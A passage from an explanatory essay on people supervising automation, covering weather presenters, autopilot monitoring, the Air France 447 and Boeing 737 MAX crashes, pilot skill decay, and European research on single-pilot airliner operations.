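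Demand for weather information does not by itself answer this argument, because an app can meet that demand. Reilly cites a 2019 Pew Research Center study in which 70% of Americans surveyed said they needed weather information every day, more than for any other local topic. Local television has a stronger claim in emergencies. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, audiences for local news programmes doubled or tripled, according to the ratings company Nielsen. But these figures cover news programmes as a whole, so viewers may have wanted reporters and live pictures of the fire more than a weather presenter.

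The main alternatives divide the presenter's functions differently.

| | Local presenter | Presenter in Atlanta | London World's artificial presenter | Weather app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selecting what matters** | A person who serves one area | A person who serves several areas | Software | Mostly the user |
| **Local meaning** | Knows roads, schools and landmarks | Limited, unless the presenter comes from the area | Only what is in the script | Precise location, but little about what the weather will do there |
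| **Familiarity** | Often years of appearances | Little at first | None | Familiar design, but no person |
| **Dangerous weather** | Live coverage, with reports from residents | Live coverage from a distance | Daily recorded bulletins | Automatic alerts |

A weather app works best on an ordinary day, when the user wants to know whether to take a coat. It can be less helpful when the forecast is uncertain or the user does not know what to ask. Someone who checks only the temperature may miss that the wind will bring down trees. Designers could put the most important risk first, and AI could write a short explanation for each user. These changes would automate the choice of what to emphasize and some of the work of explaining what the forecast means locally. As with AI-drafted medical messages, developers would need to check how often the explanations were wrong.

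People who get their forecasts on a phone can still watch a local presenter. Laubhan told Hewitt that people take their phones into a storm shelter and leave the television behind. His service streams day and night on YouTube, X, Facebook and its own apps, with weather maps, live pictures and at least six live forecasts a day. He employs three other meteorologists and has joined a network of 19 independent weather broadcasters who stand in for one another when someone is ill.

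In January 2026 an ice storm cut power in northern Mississippi, and a state commissioner told Laubhan that towns needed generators to keep their water pumps running. Within minutes Laubhan was interviewing him live, and viewers began to offer generators. A weather app could have predicted the ice, but Laubhan could also ask his audience for help. His stream and social media reached 1.5 million viewers over the next week. This total may include people outside the region or count some viewers more than once, but it suggests that a local presenter can find a large audience without a television station.

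An independent service still needs funding. Laubhan started with a loan and now has more than 20 advertisers, including a furniture store and a cement company. He refuses to charge viewers because he thinks people who cannot afford a subscription also need to know about a tornado. Viewers already knew him from his 14 years at WTVA, an advantage a young meteorologist in a town without a local weather team would not have. Television stations have trained presenters and made them familiar to the public. If stations stop doing so, fewer people may be able to follow his example.

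## Airline pilots who supervise an autopilot

On average, airline pilots fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing, and supervise the automated systems for the rest. Viewers can still check the forecast on a phone when a station removes its weather presenter, but passengers depend on the pilots if the autopilot stops working in mid-flight. The pilots must therefore always be ready to fly the aircraft themselves.

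### What the automation does on a normal flight

Pilots can combine an airliner's automatic systems in different ways or switch them off one at a time. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes the main systems on a Boeing 747-400. Airbus uses similar systems under slightly different names.

| System | What it does | What the pilots still do |
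|---|---|---|
| **Flight director** | Works out which control movements the aircraft needs and shows them on a display | Judge whether the advice makes sense |
| **Autopilot** | Moves the controls | Choose what it should do, watch it and take over if necessary |
| **Autothrottle** | Adjusts engine power | Check the speed |
| **Flight management computer** | Calculates times and fuel and steers from one point on the route to the next | Enter the route and check it against charts |
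| **Alerting system** | Reports many equipment failures and recommends action | Confirm the failure and diagnose any that the system does not identify |

Before departure, pilots enter the route into the flight computer as a list of points with courses, altitudes and speeds. During the flight they are supposed to check the computer's work, for example by making their own rough estimate of where to begin the descent. They also choose the autopilot's mode, such as holding a compass heading or following the programmed route, and a small display shows which mode is active.

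A pilot who misreads the autopilot's mode may expect the aircraft to do something it won't. Barshi (2024), in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, gives the example of Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983 after it strayed off course. Barshi, a NASA researcher who also holds an airline pilot's licence, thinks the 747 probably strayed partly because the crew did not notice that it was still holding a heading instead of following its route.

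Much of the crew's other work involves judgement and conversation. Pilots talk to air traffic controllers and enter the controllers' instructions into the automation. They study the weather radar, decide whether to fly around a storm, and warn the cabin crew about turbulence. If a passenger falls seriously ill or the destination airport closes, the captain decides whether to divert. The computer can estimate the fuel needed to reach another airport, but it cannot assess how ill the passenger is. The captain also answers for the safety of the flight, and so fills an accountability role as well as a resilience role.

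### How two pilots divide the work

At any moment one pilot is the "pilot flying" and the other is the "pilot monitoring". The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flightpath Management* (2022) advises that the pilot flying remain in charge of the aircraft's path even when the autopilot is on. The pilot monitoring should check the path too, and take on as many other tasks as possible, such as messages to the company. If the pilot flying needs to do something distracting, the two should say aloud that they are swapping roles, so that neither assumes the other is flying.

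Airlines used to call the "pilot monitoring" the "pilot not flying". According to ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA on airline training, the agency began promoting the new name in 2003 because it thought it made more sense to describe pilots by what they were doing. The new name describes monitoring as a duty in its own right, though it does not by itself make pilots better at it.

An airline's procedures can interfere with monitoring. The FAA describes one airline that required a pilot to make an announcement to passengers when the aircraft passed 10,000 feet. Controllers were also likely to be giving the crew new radio frequencies and altitudes at that height, so one pilot was talking to the passengers when both needed to listen to the controllers. The airline dropped the rule after reviewing its procedures.

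Barshi describes a pilot flying by hand as "in the loop" and one who supervises the automation as "on the loop", which is Baum and Laux's "switch". Barshi considers supervision harder, because the pilot has little to do but may have to take over at short notice.

The autopilot can also return control to the pilots on its own. If its data become unreliable, it disconnects and sets off a light and a loud alarm. The pilot flying should then take the controls and steady the aircraft while the pilot monitoring checks its path. Once the aircraft is stable, they work out what has failed and follow the procedure for that failure. They steady the aircraft first because it can get into serious trouble while both pilots are studying the fault.

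### Air France 447, from lost airspeed to stall

Air France Flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of May 31, 2009. The Airbus A330 carried 228 people, including three pilots who took turns resting. Searchers recovered its flight recorders from the floor of the Atlantic almost two years after the crash. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, then reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

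At about 02:00 UTC, as the aircraft approached a belt of storms near the equator, the captain handed over to two copilots and went to rest. The pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 flight hours, and the pilot monitoring had 6,547. The captain had implicitly made the less experienced man his deputy and left no instructions for crossing the storms. He could have crossed them himself by delaying his rest about 15 minutes, although most of the airline's captains rested at that stage of the flight.

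Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, small tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air so that the computers can calculate airspeed. At 2:10:05 the speeds did not match, and the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic control of engine power. The flight controls also switched to a mode called "alternate law". Normally the A330's computers stop a pilot from stalling the aircraft, but they did not in the version of alternate law that took effect that night.

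An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose. At cruising altitude, the normal angle of attack is close to the one that triggers the stall warning.

The aircraft rolled to the right. The pilot flying overcorrected from side to side and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. The stall warning sounded briefly. Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the pilot monitoring said "we've lost the speeds" and began to read out messages from the alerting system. He then noticed they were climbing and told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb, and the aircraft kept losing speed.

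Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selected full power and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, some 3,000 feet above its cruising altitude, and then fell. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, it was dropping at around 10,000 feet a minute, with its nose still raised and its angle of attack above 40 degrees. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

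By the time the captain returned, the stall warning was misleading. The computers ignored the angle of attack whenever the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, and without that angle they stopped the warning. The aircraft was falling so steeply that its probes measured less than this. When the pilot flying correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. At least twice, he responded by pulling up, which silenced it.

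### What the crew had to work out, and with what information

The pilots had little physical work to do in the first few seconds. The BEA explains that an A330 in alternate law practically holds level flight without nose-up or nose-down input, so the pilot flying mainly had to keep the wings level with small movements. The pilots would also have needed to correct the power setting, which was slightly too low to maintain speed. The left-hand display showed a false speed for 29 seconds and the right-hand one for about a minute at most.

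Working out what had happened was harder. The BEA found that no message on the screen showed that the computers had rejected the speed readings. The screen listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic power control, and gave a maximum speed. It gave no minimum speed, which may have encouraged the pilot flying to worry about going too fast. Another alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The flight director's guidance disappeared and reappeared several times, and at one stage it indicated a climb.

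The pilots also had trouble following each other's actions. Each pilot on an A330 has a small sidestick, and neither can easily see how far the other is moving his. It was dark and they were in cloud, so the pilot monitoring could not see the nose rising against the horizon.

Both copilots had practised losing their airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous few months, but at low altitude and without the list of error messages they saw that night. They had practised stalls early in their careers on the Airbus A320, also at low altitude, and knew in advance when each stall would come. Neither had trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude.

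The BEA also looked at other flights whose airspeed readings failed during the cruise. None of those crews carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed, and nearly all of those who heard a stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. But none of the aircraft strayed dangerously far from its path. This suggests that many crews would have failed to diagnose the fault but few would have kept pulling the nose up. The BEA attributed the pilot's first pull to surprise, but could only suggest possible reasons why the pilot kept pulling.

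Airbus and Air France already knew the probes had a problem. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the companies had begun replacing the probes on May 30, two days before the accident, and that the European regulator had studied earlier icing events and decided not to require the change. According to the BEA, the airline, manufacturer and regulators thought the risk was under control because pilots had a procedure for losing airspeed readings, but they had not examined why crews repeatedly failed to use it.

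The pilots of Flight 447 therefore only partly fit the description of a moral crumple zone. They had enough control to prevent the crash, at least for the first minute. But other organisations had relied on them as the backup for a known fault without checking that crews could recognise it or had practised dealing with it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In the Air France accident, the automation stopped flying and left the crew to take over. In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, software kept moving the aircraft's controls against the pilots' wishes. The first was a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018, and the second was an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crashed within minutes of takeoff, killing everyone on board.

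Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could adjust the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down if the angle of attack became too high. It relied on a single sensor. In both accidents that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down although the aircraft was not close to stalling. When the pilots brought the nose back up, the software waited a few seconds and pushed it down again.

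Boeing expected the crew to act as the backup by recognising a familiar fault, in which the tail adjusts without a command, and switching off the motor that moved it. But Boeing had not explained MCAS in the pilots' manual, and the symptoms were confusing because the movement kept stopping and starting and the false reading set off several other warnings. The Lion Air pilots had to solve this close to the ground, without knowing that the software existed.

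After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines which procedure to use, so the Ethiopian crew had better information. They switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from moving it back with the hand wheel, the remaining method. The pilots knew the procedure but had very little time in which it could work.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash. Before the FAA let it fly again, Boeing changed the software so that it compared two sensors and no longer pushed the nose down repeatedly. The FAA also required pilots to train for the fault in a simulator. The software changes reduced how often crews would need to rescue the aircraft, and the training better prepared them to do so.

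### How well pilots keep their skills

Researchers were measuring how quickly pilots forget long before modern cockpits. Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The trainees still handled the controls well, but had lost much of their skill at mental tasks such as recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

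An airline pilot who uses automation is still supposed to follow what it does. To see whether this keeps skills fresh, Casner and colleagues tested 16 working pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about five hours each. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. All had learned to fly by basic instruments, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle all off. None practised navigating without the flight management computer.

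Most of the pilots could still control the aircraft. During arrival, they missed about 8% of their speed targets by more than 10 knots with the autopilot on and 15% to 23% when flying by hand, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. They had more trouble during the busy task of abandoning a landing and climbing away, missing 12 of 32 speed targets in the worse of two hand-flown versions.

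The pilots did much worse at the mental part of flying. When they had to navigate with older radio equipment instead of the computer, only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Four did not set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the permitted minimum height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Nearly all could operate the equipment, so the usual problem was losing track of where they were and what came next.

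The researchers also secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and then made instruments fail. All 16 pilots remarked on it when an altimeter began to lag, but five did not compare it with the other altimeters, and 12 ended up more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. An instrument can therefore mislead pilots even after they notice that something is wrong with it.

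In the last test, the researchers blocked the pitot system so that every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false, much as on Flight 447. All 16 pilots noticed, and 15 worked out the cause, but 15 slowed the aircraft enough to trigger a stall warning. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, which the pilot flying on Flight 447 did not do when the continuous warning began. Only five added power. Half the pilots triggered at most two warnings before solving the problem, and the rest triggered four to 13.

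Conditions in the simulator differed from those on Flight 447. A 747 warns of a stall by shaking the control column, while the A330 crew had to rely mainly on a sound in a noisy cockpit. The simulator pilots also knew they were in an experiment and in no danger. Even so, at least half of these very experienced pilots had trouble making sense of the false readings or responding to the stall warning.

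### Attention during long periods of supervision

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot, flight director and autothrottle on, their thoughts had drifted from the flight 20% of the time, compared with 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director's guidance and 7% when they flew by hand without it.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (0.76). Perhaps pilots who stop following the computer's work gradually lose the ability to do it themselves. But the study measured mind wandering and performance on the same day, so it cannot show which came first. Pilots who find navigation difficult may be more inclined to leave it to the computer and think about something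 else. With only 16 volunteers, the true correlations could also be much weaker.

The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had spent their careers in less automated aircraft, so it does not show how much of the weakness came from automation. It was also harder than a normal flight because the other pilot carried out routine requests but had agreed not to point out mistakes. A normal crew might have caught some of the errors, particularly those visible to anyone looking at the chart.

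Real crews do not always catch errors. The US National Transportation Safety Board has listed many accidents and incidents in which poor monitoring played a part, and ACT ARC cites Air France Flight 447, Colgan Air Flight 3407 and Asiana Flight 214 as leading examples. Such a list cannot show how often monitoring works, because it leaves out errors that pilots noticed in time to prevent an accident.

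Long flights, as well as automation, limit how much practice pilots get. Long-haul pilots make few landings, and on the longest flights they share them with extra pilots. The pilot monitoring on Flight 447 had flown 204 hours in the previous six months but landed only nine times. He had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to keep his licence for the aircraft valid. An internal Air France safety report, which the BEA quotes, found that some of the airline's long-haul pilots had poor flying skills.

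### Practising what the automation normally does

Regulators have mostly responded by asking airlines to give pilots more practice. The BEA made 41 recommendations after Flight 447, and several concerned training, simulators and the relief of the captain. In the United States, airline pilots must practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed, flying slowly, and recovering from a stall.

In 2022 the FAA advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, including whole departures and arrivals from time to time, and to practise with different systems switched off. One exercise it suggested is a landing approach from 20 miles out without the flight director, the autothrottle or help from controllers. Airlines do not have to follow this guidance.

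Casner and colleagues' results support that variety. Eleven of their 16 pilots sometimes turned off the autopilot but left on the flight director, which shows the pilot how to move the controls. The researchers thought this probably did too little to keep up the pilots' skill at reading the instruments.

Flying by hand on real flights gives pilots practice, but it takes up attention that the crew may need for something else. The FAA therefore lets the captain decide when to do it, and says the captain should consider the weather, the traffic, the time of day and the crew's experience. It advises against blanket rules, such as a ban on flying by hand at night, and against quotas of hours unless scientific evidence supports them. This makes sense if nobody knows how much practice is enough, but it also allows an airline to encourage manual flying in its handbook while its pilots rarely do any.

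Flying an approach by hand on a clear afternoon also does little to prepare a pilot for a sudden failure at 35,000 feet. Pilots can almost never fly by hand at that height on normal flights, so they have to learn it in a simulator. But in simulator sessions, they usually know what is about to go wrong. The FAA asks airlines to include unexpected failures as well as familiar exercises.

Some evidence suggests that the usual training does not carry over to new problems. In Casner and colleagues' study, the seven pilots who at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others on any of the three failures. The researchers suggested that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar faults. The groups were too small to rule out a benefit, but the result is a reason to test training with faults that pilots have not seen.

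To test whether practicing surprise failures helps pilots, an airline could randomly assign them to its normal training or to sessions with such failures, then give both groups a new fault six months later. It could record how long each pilot took to steady the aircraft, name the problem and start the right procedure. Ordinary inspections are unlikely to provide this information, because they are rare and crews can prepare for them. The BEA reports that French authorities carried out about 80 inspections a year across Air France's 350,000 flights, and that crews generally knew what inspectors wanted to see.

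Designers can also make it easier for pilots to take over. Barshi wants automatic systems to show what they are doing, what they will do next, and when something is preventing a change the crew expects. On Flight 447, a message that the airspeed readings were unreliable would have pointed the pilots to the right procedure. The BEA also thought information about the angle of attack and how close the aircraft was to its limits would help pilots understand a stall warning. Casner and colleagues were unsure how much people can improve at monitoring a system that seldom fails, which is a reason to improve the displays as well as the training.

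### When the monitoring pilot should step in

The pilot monitoring is also a safeguard against mistakes by the pilot flying. The FAA recommends intervening in stages, first pointing out the problem, then suggesting what to do, and taking the controls if the other pilot still does not respond. An airline might require the pilot monitoring to announce that he has control after two unanswered challenges.

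On Flight 447, the pilot monitoring carried out the early stages. He saw the climb and told his colleague to go down. The BEA judged his instructions essential and good enough for the short term, but they were imprecise because he did not name an altitude or a nose angle. Once the nose began to drop, he went back to looking for the fault. Later he briefly took control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so.

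Clearer rules might have helped, but the pilot monitoring would still have had to decide that his colleague was making things worse while not understanding the situation himself. Pilots could practise this decision in a simulator. An instructor would play the pilot flying, drift off the correct path, and ignore the first challenge, and the airline could measure how soon the other pilot speaks up and takes over. Such training depends on having a second pilot in the cockpit, and some manufacturers and airlines have proposed having only one there for part of the flight.

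## Proposals to fly airliners with one pilot at the controls

Some aircraft manufacturers want to leave one pilot alone in an airliner's cockpit, at first for part of a long flight and perhaps later for all of it. Europe's aviation regulator responded by commissioning researchers to review what the second pilot does and what could replace it. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, by contrast, admitted that it had overlooked something only after it dismissed its call staff.

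European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet. On long flights, airlines often add a third or fourth so that the crew can take turns to sleep, as on Air France 447. A pilot may nap in the cockpit, but for no more than 45 minutes. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept for longer, probably outside the cockpit. Two pilots might then cover a flight that now needs three. Another proposal, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

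Airbus and Dassault asked the regulator in 2017 to review whether commercial flights could operate with one pilot, according to *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, an article in Forbes's Bosnian edition. Airbus expected the technology to be ready in some of its aircraft by 2025, and worked with the Hong Kong airline Cathay Pacific on a plan to introduce solo cruising on long flights by then. The German airline Lufthansa ran trials but had no plans to adopt the practice.

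Supporters argue that little happens during the cruise, that airlines would save on salaries and training, and that pilots are scarce. They also point out that a 1950s cockpit held a captain, a copilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, and that automation has already replaced the last three. But the two remaining pilots can check each other, and a pilot alone at the controls would lose that check.

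### What would replace the second pilot

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gave the research to a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes the work on solo cruising. The group first set out how two pilots handle a flight today, then worked out what would change in about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fire, if one pilot were alone. The evidence came from published studies, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. The experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator dealt with sleepiness and boredom, and the one in an A350 simulator dealt with normal flight and equipment failures.

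| What the second pilot supplies | Proposed replacement during solo cruising | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| **Cross-checking** | Software for predictable tasks; otherwise the pilot checks his own work | No solution that covers all tasks and decisions |
| **Shared workload** | More automation; waking the other pilot | Comfortable in normal flight, sometimes high after a complex failure |
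| **Cover for incapacity** | Sensors that monitor the pilot, and an autopilot that keeps the aircraft stable until the other pilot arrives | No single instrument detects every form of incapacity |
| **Relief from fatigue** | Longer sleep for the resting pilot | High fatigue in the pilot left alone |
| **Company** | Visits or calls from cabin crew | Boredom throughout the solo period |

In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. This is a problem for the proposal, which its supporters present partly as a way to rest pilots better. The resting pilot may sleep well, but nobody sits beside the pilot at the controls to notice if he falls asleep.

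Pilots are often groggy after sleep. Earlier studies suggest that this state, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. The researchers therefore advise against letting a pilot control the aircraft or take part in decisions immediately after waking. But most participants in the A350 experiment had difficulty following a fixed recovery period, and some thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stand by during an emergency.

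Sleep inertia did not measurably worsen how crews handled an engine fire in the A320 simulator. This is only weakly reassuring, because the study had few participants and the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. Crews also reported that it was hard to work as a team again after one pilot had been away.

In some emergencies, the sleeping pilot would have no time to wake up. If an aircraft at 35,000 feet suddenly loses cabin pressure, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds in which they can still act usefully. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask. The pilot at the controls would have no longer than that, so both could lose consciousness, and the aircraft would have to descend by itself.

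The clearest example of cross-checking came from a simulated medical emergency in the cabin. The pilot alone at the controls chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake was not corrected until the resting pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. One case is not enough to estimate how often this would happen, but no alarm would have caught the mistake, because the pilot was healthy and the aircraft was working properly.

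A second pilot also notices illness in ways that are hard to automate, by seeing sweating or a change of skin colour, hearing a confused answer or asking a question. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 simulator study in which pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and their colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Eye-tracking cameras can look for drowsiness, but sunglasses or poor light may defeat them, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their bodies. According to *Foundations of operator state monitoring system development in aviation*, no certification standards or industry guidelines exist for systems that monitor a pilot's condition. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they might find a problem too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

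A pilot flying alone would also have to stay strapped in, without a toilet break, for the whole solo period, which lasted up to 150 minutes in the experiments, including the time the other pilot needed to wake up and be briefed. Healthy pilots average a little more than two hours between toilet breaks.

### What the European regulator decided

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that solo cruising would be as safe as flying with two pilots. They did not conclude that it would be dangerous. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems in development, so they could not judge whether those systems would work. Keeping two pilots at the controls until solo cruising is shown to be as safe makes sense when a mistake could kill several hundred people.

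EASA accepted the conclusion, and its rulemaking now concentrates on introducing advanced cockpit technology while two pilots are still on board. It says that in the longer term a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew's alertness might support new ways of operating, but only after data from normal two-pilot flights have shown a safety benefit. If the monitoring system missed a drowsy pilot or raised a false alarm on those flights, the other pilot could correct the error. In *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*, AFM expects Airbus to continue its research in the meantime.

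### One pilot for the whole flight

Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, examined the more radical proposal. They relied on published research and the results for solo cruising, and did not run experiments on the proposal itself. Many small aircraft, including some business jets, already fly with one pilot. Regulators accept this partly because a crash would kill fewer people, so it does not prove that one pilot could safely fly an airliner.

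One suggested replacement for the second pilot is a trained backup on board, such as a flight attendant. This person would have to be on every flight and practise regularly, which would reduce the savings. Another is a pilot on the ground. If each flight had its own ground pilot throughout, the airline would employ as many pilots as before, and the two pilots on each flight would find it harder to communicate. If one ground pilot looked after several flights, the airline would save money, but the ground pilot would have to wait through long quiet periods and then take charge of an aircraft in trouble at short notice. Both ground arrangements would need a radio link that is reliable and secure against attack.

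The remaining option is to rely on automation, but this partly undermines the case for having a single pilot. If the only pilot collapses, the aircraft must be able to choose an airport, fly there and land, or abandon a take-off, without human help. An aircraft that can do this hardly needs a pilot for routine flying. The pilot would mainly make decisions in unforeseen events, after hours of watching a machine that seldom fails. Bainbridge criticised this combination of duties in 1983.

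### The chance that one pilot, or both, will be incapacitated

A second pilot has made a large difference when the other fell ill. Rutten and colleagues cite American accident data for 1980 to 1989 that include 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on scheduled airline flights. In all of them, the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. Another 32 cases on charter and similar flights led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, counted 98 cases between 1975 and early 2006. Most occurred on airline flights, but all ten fatal accidents involved aircraft with a single pilot.

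DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher (2004), in *In-Flight Medical Incapacitation and Impairment of U.S. Airline Pilots*, provide a rate for a worked example. They found 39 incapacitations in 85,732,000 hours of American airline flying between 1993 and 1998, or about one every 2.2 million hours. (Rutten and colleagues quote this rate as ten times lower, apparently through a misplaced decimal point.)

On a ten-hour flight, the chance that a pilot will be incapacitated is therefore about 1 in 220,000. If two pilots share that risk equally, each has a chance of about 1 in 440,000. If the risks are independent, the chance that both will be incapacitated is 1 in 440,000 multiplied by itself, or roughly 1 in 190 billion.

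A British study gives a similar figure by a different method. *The annual incapacitation rate of commercial pilots* (Evans and Radcliffe, 2012) counted 40 incapacitations, on or off duty, among 16,145 professional pilots in 2004, or 0.25% a year. If that risk is spread evenly over every hour of the year, each pilot has about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being incapacitated during a ten-hour flight.

The figure for both pilots is far too optimistic, because their risks are not independent. Both pilots breathe the same air, and both may have slept badly. DeJohn and colleagues found three flights on which more than one pilot was affected. On one of them, the flight engineer of a Boeing 727 accidentally depressurised the aircraft at 33,000 feet, and he and the captain lost consciousness. The first officer put on his oxygen mask and descended. One such flight in 85.7 million hours is equivalent to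 about 1 in 8.6 million ten-hour flights, more than 20,000 times the calculated rate. A single case can't establish a rate, but it is enough to discredit the assumption that the risks are independent.

Regulators use similar arithmetic to decide which pilots are fit to fly. Britain's aviation authority accepts a risk of incapacitation of up to 1% a year for a pilot who flies with another, which is roughly one in a million per hour. Suppose a flight lasts an hour, only a tenth of it is critical (the minutes near the ground), and the second pilot fails to save the aircraft in one of every 100 incapacitations during that time. Multiplying these risks gives a fatal accident rate of one in a billion per hour. The assumption about the second pilot is cautious. DeJohn and colleagues describe an earlier set of 800 simulator exercises with no equipment failure, of which only two would have ended in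 a crash, although the crews knew that somebody would be incapacitated.

If the second pilot were removed and not replaced, at worst every pilot incapacitation would cause a fatal crash, and the risk would rise a thousandfold, to one in a million per hour. An automatic system would have to save 999 of every 1,000 aircraft whose pilot was incapacitated to bring the risk back to its two-pilot level.

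### Why the calculation leaves out most of the second pilot's work

These figures cover only pilots who became unable to fly, so they leave out mistakes by healthy pilots, such as the simulator pilot who chose the wrong airport. In the study by DeJohn and colleagues, neither of the two accidents followed an incapacitation. In one, a captain misjudged his height on the approach because his contact lenses corrected each eye differently. In the other, the crew was exhausted. Both aircraft had more than one pilot, so a colleague does not always catch a problem.

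Subtle incapacitation is much more common. In the pilot survey, crew members reported noticing it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, more than 4,000 times the rate that DeJohn and colleagues found for complete incapacitation. The comparison is rough, because the survey did not define "subtle" and the answers probably included ordinary tiredness. The survey also misses cases that nobody noticed.

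Ordinary mistakes need a separate calculation from incapacitation. Suppose, for illustration, that a pilot makes one serious mistake in every 1,000 hours and that a colleague catches nine out of ten. In a million hours, the colleague would catch 900 mistakes, while the pilot would probably never be incapacitated. If one in 100 of those 900 mistakes would otherwise have caused a crash, the colleague would have prevented nine crashes. Nobody has published reliable values for these numbers, and a safety case that considers only incapacitation in effect treats the benefit of cross-checking as zero.

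### Emergency automatic landing

Some small aircraft have a system that can land the plane without a pilot. It takes over when it detects that the pilot is unable to fly, or when a passenger presses a button. Other systems descend automatically if the cabin loses pressure, or guide the pilot of a single-engine plane to an airport within gliding range if the engine fails. These systems are the closest existing substitutes for a second pilot in an emergency.

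Little has been published about how emergency landing systems perform in service. Rutten and colleagues could not establish how the landing system determines that a pilot is unable to fly, and found no research or detailed descriptions from companies with practical experience of such support systems. Successful rescues would show that the system can land a small aircraft with its passenger alive, but not that it meets the standard for an airliner. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. Incapacitation is so rare that nearly all of these would have to be tests.

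The button makes sense in a small aircraft, where a passenger can see that the pilot has collapsed. Airline passengers sit behind a locked door, so an airliner would depend more on automatic detection, and a false alarm might take control away from a healthy pilot. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the crews were also struggling against software that had acted on a false reading. Letting the pilot overrule the system would reduce that danger, but a confused pilot could then overrule it too.

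An automatic landing also provides only one of the second pilot's functions. It would not have questioned the choice of diversion airport or kept the other pilot awake.

### American jets that got their second pilot back

In the United States, some models of the Cessna Citation, a small jet, are approved only for two pilots, but from 1984 the FAA granted exemptions that let one pilot fly them. The agency reasoned then that no data specifically showed that this reduced safety, and that the exemptions would supply data for future rules. In September 2026, the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) announced that the agency would end the exemptions.

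Many of the people using the exemptions had stopped meeting the conditions attached. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) describes incomplete records, training on the wrong equipment and falsified checks. Of 14 training providers in one category, 13 lost their exemptions or were refused extensions. The FAA also reviewed 18 years of accidents and found that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of similar Citations approved for single-pilot flight.

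Both groups in that comparison flew alone, so it does not measure what a second pilot adds. The age of the aircraft or the poor training may explain some of the difference. Still, the agency had allowed the practice for some 40 years before a review begun in 2024 uncovered these problems. The matter may not be closed. *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, thinks extra training and changes to the aircraft could justify considering a new route to single-pilot flying.

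### Safety arguments and pilots' jobs

Pilots' unions oppose both European proposals. Their European association, the European Cockpit Association, argues that the real aim of solo cruising is to stretch the legal limits on how long a crew may work. The economic analysis by Rutten and colleagues gives this some support. They expect airlines to pay for new equipment, procedures and training and to gain little financially unless regulators extend those limits, though they found no sign that anyone plans to.

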